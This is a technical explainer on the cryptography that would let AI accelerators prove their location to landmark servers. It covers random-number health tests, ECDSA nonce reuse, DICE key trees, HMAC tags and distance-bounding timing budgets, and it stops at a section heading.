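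**C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α)/H⌉**

The brackets mean rounding up. For H = 0.5 and α = 2⁻²⁰, the cutoff is C = 1 + 20/0.5 = 41. A better source, with H = 1, would have a cutoff of 21.

With an α of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, a source that produces 50,000 one-bit samples a second could set off a false alarm as often as every 21 seconds. With α = 2⁻⁴⁰, the cutoff rises to 81 and false alarms occur at most once every 255 days on average. Sönmez Turan and colleagues recommend a value between these two, but allow lower ones. OpenTitan also reduces disruption from false alarms by shutting the source down only after two failed test windows in a row.

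The second standard test, the adaptive proportion test, catches a source that has become biased but is not stuck. It counts how many bits in a window of 1,024 have the same value as the first, including the first itself. With α = 2⁻²⁰, the test raises an alarm when the count reaches 589 if H is 1, or about 790 if H is 0.5.

Hill (2024), in *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, argues that these cutoffs make both tests weak for most designs. Laboratories rate sources cautiously, often at less than half the entropy that the balance of 0s and 1s would suggest. Suppose a source outputs equal numbers of each but has a rating of 0.5. If it drifts until 70% of its bits are 1s, a window will contain about 717 of them, well short of the cutoff of 790. A cutoff of 589 would catch the change almost at once. The source would still meet its rating, but a drift that large could mean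 that someone is tampering with it. NIST lets designers choose stricter cutoffs if they justify them, and an accelerator's designers should do so.

Neither test detects a source that alternates 010101 forever, which is completely predictable but has no bias and never produces two identical bits in a row. OpenTitan adds a test that counts changes between neighbouring bits. But no test of this kind can detect a sequence that merely looks random, and an owner might be able to produce one by injecting a signal through the power supply.

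Firmware can also defeat the tests, because OpenTitan lets it switch them off and replace the noise with its own bits. This is useful to engineers, but an owner who got his own code running could choose the chip's random numbers, so the manufacturer should disable the feature at start-up. The module should also avoid making keys from the seed that OpenTitan provides immediately after a reset, because that seed skips conditioning and gets a shorter health test by default.

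### Why a repeated signature nonce reveals the private key

If the chip signs its replies with ECDSA, a common signature scheme, every signature needs its own secret nonce.

ECDSA does its arithmetic modulo a large prime q, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by q. Call the private key d. To sign a message, the chip hashes it to a number z and picks a random nonce k. It calculates a number r from k by a method that nobody can reverse in practice, and then calculates

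s = (z + rd)/k mod q.

The signature is the pair (r, s). The owner can see r, s and z because the messages cross his network. That gives him one equation with two unknowns, k and d, which he can't solve. But if the chip uses the same k for a second message, r is also the same, and he has two equations:

s₁ = (z₁ + rd)/k and s₂ = (z₂ + rd)/k.

Subtracting one from the other eliminates d, so he can find k and then the private key:

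**k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂) mod q**

**d = (s₁k − z₁)/r mod q**

For a toy example, let q = 23, r = 9, z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 11, and suppose the two signatures have s₁ = 18 and s₂ = 1. Then k = −7/17, which is 5 modulo 23, because 5 × 17 = 85 and −7 both leave a remainder of 16. The private key is d = (18 × 5 − 4)/9 = 86/9, which is 7, because 7 × 9 = 63 and 86 both leave a remainder of 17. With real 256-bit numbers, a laptop can do this calculation in well under a second.

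An owner who can predict k can compute the key from one signature using the second formula. Even a slight bias in k can reveal the key to someone who collects enough signatures, and a chip that signs every location check will produce plenty.

### Deterministic nonces

The standard remedy is to calculate the nonce k from the private key and the message. The widely used RFC 6979 does this with an HMAC-based generator. Different messages give unrelated nonces, and the same message always gives the same nonce and the same signature. If the noise source fails after the chip has generated its private key, the failure can no longer expose that key through the chip's signatures.

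Deterministic nonces don't help if the private key was guessable, and they make some physical attacks easier. In one, the owner sends the chip the same challenge twice and disturbs the second calculation, for instance with a voltage pulse, so that z changes after the chip has calculated k. This gives him two signatures with the same k and different values of z. If he can guess the corrupted z, he can use the formulas above to calculate the private key, and he can check each guess against the public key. Repeating one calculation many times also lets him average out the noise in his measurements of the chip's power use.

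A good compromise is to calculate k from the private key, the message and a fresh random number. A working generator then changes k even when the message repeats, and if the generator fails, different messages still give different values of k. The chip should also verify each signature before releasing it, which catches many faulty calculations.

### What the verifier can check

From outside the chip, the verifier can do little more than look for repeated values. If one chip signs two different messages with the same r, its private key is exposed and the verifier should revoke that key. Repeated chip nonces are also a warning sign.

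Checking for duplicate public keys catches only very weak device secrets. If the secrets had 32 bits of entropy, a batch of 100,000 chips would contain about one matching pair. With 64 bits, a million chips would almost certainly contain none, but an owner with a data centre full of accelerators could still find a secret by brute force.

Statistical tests on the chip's output can't show that it is unpredictable to an attacker, because a DRBG whose seed the attacker knows will pass them all. Raw noise from a good source usually fails them. NIST once approved a generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, whose constants could have let whoever chose them predict its output. According to a NIST press release carried by Dark Reading (2014), NIST recommended against using it after news reports in September 2013 raised doubts about its trustworthiness, and later removed it from the draft standard.

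The verifier therefore has to rely on certification. Under Part B, a laboratory analyses at least a million raw samples. It also restarts the source 1,000 times and takes 1,000 samples after each restart, to check whether the output repeats. The laboratory assigns the source the lowest of the resulting entropy estimates, and fails it if the restart data give less than half the initial estimate. The restart test matters for an accelerator because the owner can restart it at any time.

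However, the laboratory does these restarts under normal operating conditions, while a smuggler could chill the chip or lower its voltage. Sönmez Turan and colleagues also assume that the developer makes a good-faith effort, so their tests wouldn't expose a manufacturer that had replaced the noise with a sequence it could predict.

Caliptra is an open design, but it takes its raw noise from a circuit the chip maker supplies, and CHIPS Alliance leaves both analogue circuits and certification out of the project's scope. Two accelerators with identical Caliptra modules could therefore have very different noise sources. The verifier needs a certificate for the noise source on the actual accelerator. It also needs a design review that covers extreme temperatures and voltages, the firmware controls, and how the chip generates its signature nonces.

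A specification can also reduce how often the chip needs random numbers. HMAC doesn't need a new random value from the chip for each answer. If the chip and the landmarks agreed on HMAC keys before the chip left the factory, it would need good random numbers mainly at the factory, where the manufacturer controls the temperature and voltage. It would need them again whenever it replaced those keys, and by then a smuggler might have the chip.

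## Deriving keys and authenticating messages

A chip that used the device secret itself as its HMAC key would have to share it with every landmark.

The owner could also send his own chip any number of nonces and measure its power use each time it computes a response. Each measurement may reveal a little about the secret key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* gives a top speed of about 1.3 million HMAC computations a second. At that rate, he could collect a billion measurements in about 13 minutes.

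The module should therefore use the device secret only at start-up, and only to derive other keys. This limits the owner to a few measurements per restart. At ten restarts a second and one measurement per restart, collecting a billion measurements would take about three years. NIST's standard on the subject, *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions* (Chen, 2022), likewise requires that a key used to derive other keys be used for nothing else.

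### A tree of keys

The derived keys form a tree with the device secret at the root. The table shows one that would suit location attestation.

| Key | Derived from | What it does | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device secret | Nothing | Derives other keys | Only if the manufacturer registers the chip again |
| Identity key | Device secret | Signs a certificate for the attestation key | With the device secret |
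| Firmware secret | Device secret and a hash of the firmware | Derives other keys | With every firmware update |
| Attestation key | Firmware secret | Signs statements for the verifier | With every firmware update |
| Location key | Firmware secret | Derives landmark keys | With every firmware update |
| Landmark key | Location key and the landmark's name | Derives period keys | With every firmware update |
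| Period key | Landmark key and the month | Computes tags for one landmark | Every month, and with every firmware update |

The identity and attestation keys are private keys for digital signatures. The location key has its own branch because deriving it from the attestation key would break Chen's rule.

The period keys limit how long a stolen key is useful, because a thief who has Osaka's key for December can't calculate the one for January. The chip doesn't have to store the derived keys, because it can derive them again after each restart.

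### How labels separate the keys

Chen gives several key derivation functions. The simplest uses a counter:

**K(i) = HMAC(K_in, i ‖ Label ‖ 0x00 ‖ Context ‖ L)**

K_in is the parent key, and ‖ joins strings end to end. The label describes the new key's purpose, the context specifies who will use it and when, and L is its length in bits. The zero byte 0x00 marks the end of the label. HMAC with the SHA-256 hash function produces 256 bits at a time, so a 256-bit key needs only K(1). For a 512-bit key, the chip computes K(1) and K(2) and joins them. The code in OpenTitan's *Software APIs* puts the fields in the same order.

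Suppose the module derives one key for location checks and another for encrypting stored data. The inputs might be:

- 1 ‖ "location" ‖ 0x00 ‖ "Osaka, 2026-12" ‖ 256
- 1 ‖ "storage" ‖ 0x00 ‖ "registry records" ‖ 256

The two keys have the same parent but are otherwise unrelated, so learning the storage key doesn't help someone answer the Osaka landmark.

The boundaries between fields have to be unambiguous, which fixed-length fields ensure. If a designer simply joined the landmark's name to the number of the month, landmark "Osaka1" in month 2 and landmark "Osaka" in month 12 would both give "Osaka12", and therefore the same key.

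Labels also fail if the owner can choose them. Suppose a module derives storage keys and gives them to the owner's software, which is reasonable if the data are his. If the software can supply the label, the owner can request a "storage" key with the label "location" and get the key he needs for his decoy. The module must therefore set the label itself, based on which function the software called.

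The hardware can enforce the separation too. According to slides from Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, Caliptra's firmware gets only a handle, a number that refers to a key without revealing it. The hardware can also limit a key to one operation, such as signing. This fits the "limited interface" that Avellar and Grunewald want between the stored keys and the rest of the chip. For location attestation, the interface could be little more than a command that takes a nonce and returns a tag.

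### Tying the keys to the firmware

The firmware secret in the table comes from the DICE standard, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out what happens each time the chip resets:

1. Start-up code that the owner can't change runs first. It alone can read the device secret.
2. It hashes the next piece of firmware.
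3. It computes the firmware secret from the device secret and that hash.
4. It cuts off access to the device secret until the next reset and wipes any copies from memory.
5. It starts the firmware and gives it the firmware secret.

The calculation in the third step is

**firmware secret = HMAC(device secret, H(firmware)),**

where H is the hash function. The standard also allows a plain hash of the two values, but notes that HMAC protects the device secret better.

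If the owner changes one bit of the firmware, its hash changes, and so does every key derived from it. The chip should already refuse firmware without the manufacturer's signature. But if the owner gets past that check, for instance with a well-timed voltage pulse, the modified firmware starts with a different secret and can't derive the landmark keys.

The firmware can repeat the process for the next layer of software, using its own secret in place of the device secret. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* requires each layer to destroy or lock away its secret before the next one starts. Sisinni and colleagues extend the chain to the programs on the main processor. For location checks, the chain should stop at the last layer that can use the location keys, because otherwise every routine software update would change those keys.

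DICE doesn't hash its own start-up code, so the verifier has to trust that code completely. It also hashes the firmware only at start-up, so it doesn't detect an owner who later exploits a bug in approved firmware that already has the right keys.

### What happens to location checks after an update

Suppose the manufacturer replaces firmware version 7 with version 8. The chip restarts with a new firmware secret, so it has a new attestation key that the verifier has never seen, and the old landmark keys no longer work. Without some way to introduce the new keys, every updated chip would look like a decoy.

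The identity key solves this because it doesn't depend on the firmware. In Google's profile, the start-up code derives the identity key and uses it to sign a certificate for the new attestation key. It then destroys the private half of the identity key before any other firmware runs. The certificate can include the firmware's hash. The verifier checks that the identity key belongs to a registered chip and that the hash is on the manufacturer's list of approved versions. The chip can then set up new keys with each landmark without anyone visiting it.

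The new keys also block decoys that use keys leaked from version 7, but only once the verifier stops accepting that version, so it has to set a deadline. Rejecting version 7 on the day the patch comes out will make thousands of legitimate accelerators fail their checks until their owners restart them, but a three-month wait gives a smuggler that much longer to use the decoys. A few weeks seems reasonable for an ordinary fix, and a few days if someone is already exploiting the flaw. The restart also has to be a cold reset, because the module's start-up code, as specified in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, derives keys only then and not when the firmware updates without one.

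Google's profile has a second secret that stays the same across firmware updates. It depends on who signed the firmware, not on the firmware itself, so new versions can still decrypt old data. Deriving the landmark keys from this secret would keep updates from disrupting them, but a key leaked from version 7 would remain valid under version 8, so the smuggler could keep using it after the patch.

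### Why HMAC hashes twice

Once the chip and a landmark share a key K, the chip answers a message m with the tag

**HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m)).**

The chip first pads K with zeros to the length of one block of the hash function, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256. The constants ipad and opad are the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C, repeated to the same length. They turn K into two different keys, one for the inner hash and one for the outer.

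Using a single hash, H(K ‖ m), to authenticate a message m is insecure with SHA-256. SHA-256 processes a message block by block, and its output is its complete internal state after the last block. Anyone who sees the tag can load it into their own copy of SHA-256 and continue hashing to get a valid tag for a longer message that starts with m, without knowing K.

If a reply contains the nonce followed by any notices about the chip's status, the owner could take a genuine tag and extend the message with "away for repair until June". A landmark that accepted only messages of one fixed length would be safe, but the flaw would return if someone later added an optional field. HMAC prevents this attack because its outer hash hides the inner hash's final state, which the owner would need to extend the message.

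Putting the key last, as H(m ‖ K), has a different weakness. Two messages of the same length with the same hash also have the same tag, whatever the key. Nobody can find such a pair for SHA-256, but researchers have found them for the older MD5 and SHA-1. HMAC's security doesn't rely on these pairs being hard to find.

### How long the tag should be

The chip can shorten its tag by sending only the first t bits. An attacker without the key can only guess the tag, and each guess is right with probability 2^−t. He can't test guesses on his own computer, because only the landmark's response shows whether a guess is correct.

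Suppose a smuggler has 10,000 decoys, and each sends the landmark one guess a minute. That makes about 5.3 billion guesses a year.

| Tag length | Expected successful guesses per year |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1.2 |
| 64 bits | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 128 bits | Practically none |

A correctly guessed tag passes only one check, and the billions of failed guesses before it should have alerted the verifier long before then. A 64-bit tag would be enough, but a 128-bit tag takes only 16 bytes, so there is little reason to use a shorter one. These figures assume a strong key. If an attacker can guess the key, a longer tag doesn't help, because the attacker can test guesses offline against a single genuine tag.

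### Where AES is needed

AES is the standard block cipher. It encrypts 16 bytes at a time under a key, and anyone with the key can decrypt them. The module needs AES only when somebody has to recover the original data, because HMAC can't be reversed.

The main use of encryption here is to protect keys stored outside the module, which is called wrapping. The chip can derive its own keys again after a restart, but it can't recreate a key that it agreed with a landmark, so it can wrap that key and store it in the board's flash chip. The standard AES key-wrap method turns a 32-byte key into 40 bytes and detects any changes, so keys for 50 landmarks take up 2,000 bytes. The wrapping key should have its own label and stay inside the module. A simpler alternative is to agree on new keys after each restart and store nothing.

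AES can also encrypt a session, as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already do with keys derived for each session. The timed exchange doesn't need encryption, because the landmark never reuses a nonce, so the nonce and its tag reveal nothing useful to an eavesdropper. Encryption is worthwhile only for the messages around the exchange, if they contain details the owner wants to keep from competitors.

A module without a hash engine can authenticate messages with CMAC, which uses AES to compute a tag. CMAC can also replace HMAC in key derivation. Nvidia's documentation for Jetson, its range of small computers for robots and other devices, describes a hardware function that derives keys this way, using a label and a context. Chen prefers HMAC unless the chip has only AES or CMAC saves resources. With CMAC, someone who knows the parent key and can choose enough of the input may be able to force the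 derived key to a value chosen in advance, which matters if two parties are both supposed to influence the key.

A module built only for location checks could therefore do without AES, but most designs include it anyway.

### Tags or signatures?

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes the usual proposal, in which the chip signs the landmark's challenge with its private key. The table compares signing with HMAC. ECDSA P-384 is a common signature scheme. ML-DSA-87 is the strongest version of ML-DSA, a newer scheme that NIST chose to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The times are for Caliptra's circuits at 400 MHz, and the ML-DSA figures come from CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification*.

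| | HMAC | ECDSA P-384 | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compute | 0.0008 ms, or 0.005 ms if a processor passes the data in and out | 2.33 ms | 0.37 ms on average, 0.09 ms at best |
| Radius this adds if the verifier subtracts nothing | 0.1–0.5 km | 233 km | 37 km on average |
| Size of the answer | 16–32 bytes | 96 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Secure against quantum computers | Yes, with a 256-bit key | No | Probably |
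| Who can check it | Anyone with the secret key | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who could have made it | The chip, or anyone else with the secret key | Only the chip | Only the chip |

HMAC is about 3,000 times as fast as ECDSA in hardware. With HMAC, the verifier can ignore computing time and overestimate the distance by at most half a kilometre.

ML-DSA signing is fast, but the time it takes varies. The chip makes a candidate signature, checks whether it would reveal anything about the private key, and starts again if so. It needs 3.85 attempts on average, but about one signature in a thousand needs more than 23, which would take over 2 ms. The verifier can safely subtract only the time for one attempt. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 µs for signing at 600 MHz, which matches the specification's time for a single attempt. The specification's average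 at that speed is 245 µs.

These speeds also depend on dedicated circuits. lowRISC's *A side-channel-hardened hardware-accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* describes a design that runs mostly in software and needs about 800,000 cycles per attempt, compared with 36,700 for Adam's Bridge. At 400 MHz, the lowRISC design would take about 2 ms per attempt.

ML-DSA signatures are also inconveniently large. Internet packets usually hold about 1,500 bytes, so each signature takes four packets, while an HMAC tag fits easily into one. The landmark can't stop its clock until the last packet arrives.

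Another quantum-resistant scheme, LMS, uses only hash functions, but each key can make only a limited number of signatures. A key limited to 32,768 signatures would last about 23 days if the chip signed one response a minute. Caliptra uses LMS only to check firmware signatures, not to make its own.

The owner can measure signature circuits, as he can HMAC. CHIPS Alliance tested whether the power use of its ECDSA circuit depended on the private key and found no leakage after 20,000 signatures. But the circuit can make that many in 47 seconds, so the test is little evidence of security against an owner who has months. Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues took up to a million measurements of Adam's Bridge and found no leakage of the simplest kind in its critical circuits. The protection triples the circuit's area, to 0.11 mm² on a 5 nm process, and makes signing 38% slower. That is well worth it, since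 an H100's die is 814 mm².

### How urgent is the quantum threat?

A large quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from the public key. The best known quantum attack on HMAC only speeds up guessing the key, and a 256-bit key would still take about 2^128 steps to find.

Location checks need signatures that no one can forge while the chip is still in use. A forged answer to last year's nonce is worthless, so these checks avoid the main worry for most encrypted data, which is that someone will record it today and decrypt it years later. An identity key has to last as long as the chip, and the manufacturer can't add new signature circuits after the sale. A 2022 US memorandum told federal agencies to move to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2035, and an accelerator designed now could still be running then.

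It therefore makes sense to build ML-DSA into new designs and to provide identity keys for both ECDSA and ML-DSA. If the verifier requires both signatures, an attacker has to break both schemes. This guards against quantum computers and against a flaw in ML-DSA, which is much younger than ECDSA. Chip area is not an obstacle, since a later version of the CHIPS Alliance specification fits ML-DSA and a quantum-resistant key-agreement method into the same 0.11 mm².

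### Stopping landmarks from impersonating the chip

HMAC's weakness is that the landmark holds the same key as the chip. A dishonest employee could copy the keys and sell them to a smuggler, whose decoy would then pass every check. Someone who controls a landmark can already report false times, but that ability ends when they lose control of it, while stolen keys keep working.

Shared keys also make poor evidence. If an owner disputes a result, the landmark can't prove that the chip made a tag, because the landmark could have made it too. Signatures are better because they prove that the chip answered, but everyone still has to trust the landmark's report of how quickly it did.

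One remedy is the tree of derived keys, in which a central key server holds each chip's location key and gives every landmark only its own key for the current month. This makes the key server a much better target than any landmark, because anyone who copied the location keys of a million chips, only 32 MB of data, could impersonate all of them to every landmark. Each chip would also have to send the server a new location key after every firmware update.

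The other remedy is to use a signature once, to set up an HMAC key, before the timing starts:

1. The landmark picks a random number, computes a public value from it by the Diffie–Hellman method, and sends the public value with a nonce.
2. The chip does the same with its own random number. It signs both public values, the nonce and the names of both parties with its attestation key.
3. The landmark checks the signature, the certificates and the firmware's hash.
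4. Each side combines its own random number with the other's public value. Both arrive at the same result, which nobody else can calculate, and derive an HMAC key from it with the label "location".
5. The landmark starts sending timed challenges, and the chip answers them with HMAC tags.

The signature is now outside the timed part, so even one that takes 2.33 ms adds nothing to the measured time. To protect against quantum computers, the two sides can replace Diffie–Hellman with ML-KEM, whose three stages take 11, 14 and 20 µs in Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues' design.

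The owner can relay the first four steps to Shanghai, because nobody is timing them. This is harmless only if the HMAC key never leaves the module. He might also generate the random number on the decoy in Tokyo and have the real chip sign the decoy's public value. If the chip signed it, the decoy would have the HMAC key and could answer every timed challenge from Tokyo. The attestation key must never sign a public value from outside the module as if it were the chip's own. If the same key also signs other reports that include data the owner supplies, each kind of message needs its own label, so that a landmark can't accept one kind as another.

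The table compares what a thief would gain under each arrangement. For the last column, we assume that chips and landmarks agree on new keys every day.

| What the thief copies | One HMAC key per chip, shared by all landmarks | Separate keys for each landmark and month | Signed key exchange every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One landmark's keys | He can impersonate the chips to every landmark until they get new keys | He can impersonate the chips to that landmark until the month ends | He can impersonate the chips to that landmark until the day ends |
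| The central server's records | The same, if the server keeps the keys | He can impersonate every chip to every landmark until the chips get new location keys | Nothing, because the server holds only public keys |
| What the chip needs | HMAC | HMAC, and a safe way to send its location key to the server | HMAC, signatures, key exchange and good random numbers |

The signed exchange is the best choice for a new accelerator because it adds only tiny circuits and little daily work. With 10,000 chips and five landmarks, the landmarks would check 50,000 signatures a day. Even Caliptra's circuit, which takes 3.06 ms to verify an ECDSA signature, could check them all in under three minutes. The main drawback is that the chip needs fresh random numbers every day. Derived keys are a reasonable fallback for a chip that can compute HMAC but has no random number generator that the verifier trusts.

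## Running the timed exchange

The slow steps in a location check, such as making and checking signatures, should happen before or after the timed exchange. Only the nonce and the HMAC tag need to be sent while the landmark is timing.

### The protocol, message by message

The standard parts can fit together in several ways, and the following is one of them. It begins with the untimed key exchange described earlier, except that the landmark now signs too:

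1. The landmark sends its name, a nonce and its public value.
2. The security module replies with its own nonce and public value, its certificates, and a signature over both sides' names, nonces and public values.
3. The landmark checks the signature, the certificates, the firmware version and the chip's registry entry. It then sends its own signature over the same values.
4. The module checks that signature, and both sides derive the same session key, K.

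The timed phase consists of two messages, which the landmark and the chip repeat about 20 times:

1. The landmark records the time and sends one packet with a round number and a new 128-bit nonce.
2. The module computes an HMAC of the round number and nonce with K, and sends back the first 128 bits. Once the whole reply has arrived, the landmark records the time again and checks the tag.

The close is untimed:

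1. The module signs a list of the nonces it answered and erases K.
2. The landmark compares this list with its own, adds the times it measured, signs the result and sends it to the verifier.

The landmark has already used the tags to verify that the chip answered, and the module's closing signature lets everyone else verify it too. The list also shows whether the owner fed the module any nonces that the landmark never sent.

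All these messages pass through the host server, because most accelerators can't communicate directly over the internet. The owner controls the host, so the protocol must work even if the owner tampers with it. An implementation guide from IAPS says that the host's CPU should only relay messages that the accelerator has signed, and never generate them. In the guide's design, chips connect to landmarks over TLS, the encryption that websites use. If the host's software runs that connection, the host holds the TLS keys, so those keys can't authenticate the accelerator. K must therefore be a separate key that stays inside the module.

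| Phase | What the module does | What the host should do | What a dishonest host could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Signs its own public value and derives K | Relay the messages | If it substitutes its own public value, the signature is wrong and the landmark stops |
| Timed phase | Computes one tag per round | Relay one packet each way | It can delay the reply, which enlarges the circle, but it can't make a tag |
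| Close | Signs the list of nonces and erases K | Relay the messages | It can withhold the list, and the landmark then discards the session |

If a packet gets lost, the landmark must send a new nonce. If it repeated the old one, the owner could use the first copy to fetch the answer from Shanghai, pretend that the packet never arrived, and have the decoy in Tokyo answer the second copy at once. The module should also answer each round number only once and end the session after, say, 100 rounds. An owner who wants to learn K by measuring the module's power use then gets few measurements before K changes.

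### Why one packet is enough

Computer scientists call this kind of protocol distance bounding. They developed it for much shorter distances, such as the distance between a door lock and a contactless card. A thief could open the door by relaying radio messages between the lock and a card still in its owner's pocket across town. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) described the first defence against this attack based on timing.

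Radio signals travel about 30 cm per nanosecond. The lock can confirm that a card is within a metre only if the answer arrives within about 7 nanoseconds. No card can compute an HMAC that quickly. Even Caliptra's circuit takes 800 nanoseconds, long enough for a signal to reach a card 120 m away and return.

Brands and Chaum therefore removed the computation from the timed phase. The lock sends one random bit, and the card immediately sends back a random bit of its own. After n rounds, the card authenticates all the bits with a tag or signature. A thief's device beside the lock could get the distant card's replies early only by guessing the lock's bits, and it would guess all n correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ.

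Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, moved the cryptography before the timed rounds. The lock sends a nonce, and both sides use it and a shared key to compute two rows of n bits. In each timed round, the lock sends a random bit that selects a row. The card replies with the next bit from that row and discards the corresponding bit from the other, which takes only a few logic gates.

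A thief can again question the card early with a guess. Half the time, he guesses the right row and gets the right answer. Otherwise the card discards the bit he needed, and he has a 50% chance of guessing it. His chance per round is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and his chance of passing all n rounds is (3/4)ⁿ. Getting this below one in a million takes 49 rounds, compared with 20 for Brands and Chaum's protocol.

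The timed exchange with an accelerator doesn't require single-bit rounds, because the landmarks measure delays in milliseconds. An HMAC that takes 0.005 ms adds half a kilometre at fibre speed. Sending a 100-byte packet at a gigabit per second takes 0.0008 ms, which adds 80 m. The landmark can therefore put a whole 128-bit nonce in one packet, and an owner who tries to guess the nonce or the tag succeeds with probability 1/2¹²⁸. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol would need 309 rounds to match that. Those rounds would take almost three seconds between Osaka and Tokyo and wouldn't make the distance estimate any more precise.

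Hancke and Kuhn assume that the card doesn't help an accomplice who is closer to the lock, and they note that Brands and Chaum's protocol doesn't prevent such help either. A smuggler is both the chip's owner and the accomplice, and would give the decoy everything it needs. Changing the messages can't prevent this. The timing works only because the module does not release K, even to its owner.

### How to spend 9.6 milliseconds

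Suppose the Osaka landmark is used to rule out all of China. The nearest point, in Jilin, is 960 km away, so at fibre speed the chip's answer must arrive within 9.6 ms. A round trip to Tokyo takes 9.33 ms on average, which leaves 0.27 ms for the host and the security module. Of the 9.33 ms, the 400 km distance accounts for at least 4 ms, and detours, queues and equipment account for the rest.

An HMAC can be computed well within the time limit, but an ECDSA P-384 signature takes Caliptra's circuit 2.33 ms. That would bring the total to 11.66 ms and the radius to 1,166 km, so a chip that really is in Tokyo would fail the check.

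The verifier could subtract the 2.33 ms signing time, but only if the chip can never sign faster than that. Hancke and Kuhn faced the same problem with cards that take their clock signal from the reader, because an attacker could speed up the clock. An accelerator's owner might similarly speed up the module. If it ran 20% faster, a signature would take 1.94 ms, and the chip could be 39 km outside the circle the verifier calculated. Each millisecond cut from the assumed signing time would add 100 km. With HMAC, the verifier can avoid this problem by subtracting nothing.

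Other security modules are often slower than Caliptra's. Microchip gives 7.2 ms for a P-384 signature in one of its modules. OpenTitan's *Introduction to OTBN* gives 1,697,985 clock cycles, which would take 4.24 ms at 400 MHz. Texas Instruments (2025) reports 0.018 ms for an HMAC on a 32 MHz microcontroller, so even modest hardware is fast enough.

The way software calls the module can affect the timing more than the arithmetic does. Texas Instruments' *CC27xx HSM Timing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a hash takes about 0.11 ms in another of the company's chips, whether the message is 3 bytes long or 252. Most of that time must be fixed overhead for each request. An HMAC made from two such requests would take 0.22 ms, which is most of the 0.27 ms. A module for location checks should therefore compute the whole tag on a single command.

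Full attestation reports, in which the device signs a description of its identity and firmware, are far too slow for the timed phase. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) timed 100 attestations of a protected virtual machine on an Intel CPU together with an Nvidia H200 GPU. The attestations took 1.16 seconds on average, even though the software that checked the reports ran on the same server. At 100 km per millisecond, this corresponds to 116,000 km, almost three times the Earth's circumference. *TPM-Attest* (2026) reports that a TPM on an ordinary computer took 2.10 seconds to produce its signed report.

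| Answer | Time | Distance it adds |
|---|---|---|
| HMAC, Caliptra at 400 MHz | 0.0008–0.005 ms | 0.1–0.5 km |
| HMAC, Texas Instruments microcontroller at 32 MHz | 0.018 ms | 1.8 km |
| ECDSA P-384 signature, Caliptra at 400 MHz | 2.33 ms | 233 km |
| ECDSA P-384 signature, OpenTitan if run at 400 MHz | 4.24 ms | 424 km |
| ECDSA P-384 signature, Microchip module | 7.2 ms | 720 km |
| ECDSA P-256 signature, Texas Instruments CC27xx | 23.63 ms | 2,363 km |
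| Attestation of an Intel CPU and an H200 | 1,161 ms | 116,100 km |
| TPM report | 2,100 ms | 210,000 km |

Schambach and colleagues' figure doesn't show how much of the 1.16 seconds the GPU itself used. According to Intel (2026), client software calls Nvidia's library, which requests the GPU's report from the driver, and a remote Nvidia service usually checks the report. Intel warns that the nonce may expire if that service is slow, but gives no typical times. There seems to be no published time for the GPU's report alone, or for a short HMAC that travels through the driver to a GPU's security processor and back. This budget requires the HMAC time, which an engineer with an H100 and suitable firmware could probably measure in an afternoon.

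Attestation reports are still useful in the untimed set-up, where a delay of a second hardly matters. Nvidia's GPUs already supply much of what the landmark would check during set-up. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU signs its report with a key derived from a fused secret and the GPU's firmware, and a chain of five certificates authenticates that key.

### Why variation matters as well as the average

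The verifier has to subtract the shortest time an attestation could take, not the average. If every attestation took exactly 1.16 seconds and the owner couldn't speed it up, the verifier could subtract 1.16 seconds without losing precision. But Schambach and colleagues' times had a standard deviation of 31 ms. If the verifier assumed that the shortest time was three standard deviations below the average, a typical honest reply would still contain 94 ms of unexplained delay, equivalent to 9,400 km.

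Queues inside the hardware also make response times vary. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports that one type of AMD processor takes about 4.4 ms to produce an attestation report and handles requests one at a time. When ten requests arrived together, the last took about 44 ms. If ten landmarks challenged an accelerator at once and each HMAC took 0.005 ms, the last landmark's challenge would wait 0.045 ms, adding 4.5 km to its distance estimate. The landmarks could avoid this delay by taking turns.

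Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, show how variation can hide a relay. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the accelerator's package, so that messages bypass the host and go straight to a base station at the data centre. The verifier accepts replies up to a threshold that 99.9% of honest replies meet. An owner can then move the chip away and relay its messages over fibre, as long as the relayed replies still meet the threshold. If the threshold is T_max and the fastest honest reply takes T_fast, the longest relay he can hide is roughly

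**d = v(T_max − T_fast)/2,**

where v is again the speed of light in fibre.

In their simulation of ordinary 5G, T_fast was 17.11 ms and T_max was 56.40 ms. The formula then gives about 3,900 km, but it assumes that every relayed reply is as fast as the fastest honest one. When they simulated relays, only 0.4% of replies missed the threshold at 1,000 km, but all did at 2,000 km. Ordinary 5G can hide such long relays mainly because a device may have to wait up to 10 ms for its turn to transmit. A reply delayed a few milliseconds by a relay is often sent in the same turn as it would have been without the delay.

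Rajaraman and colleagues also simulated a low-latency type of 5G, which gives devices a turn every 1.25 ms. The gap between the fastest reply and the threshold shrank to 2.60 ms, and every reply through a relay of 300 km or more missed the threshold. This is a large improvement, but the simulated network had only one device. The design also needs new hardware in every accelerator and a private base station at every approved site.

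### Taking the fastest reply

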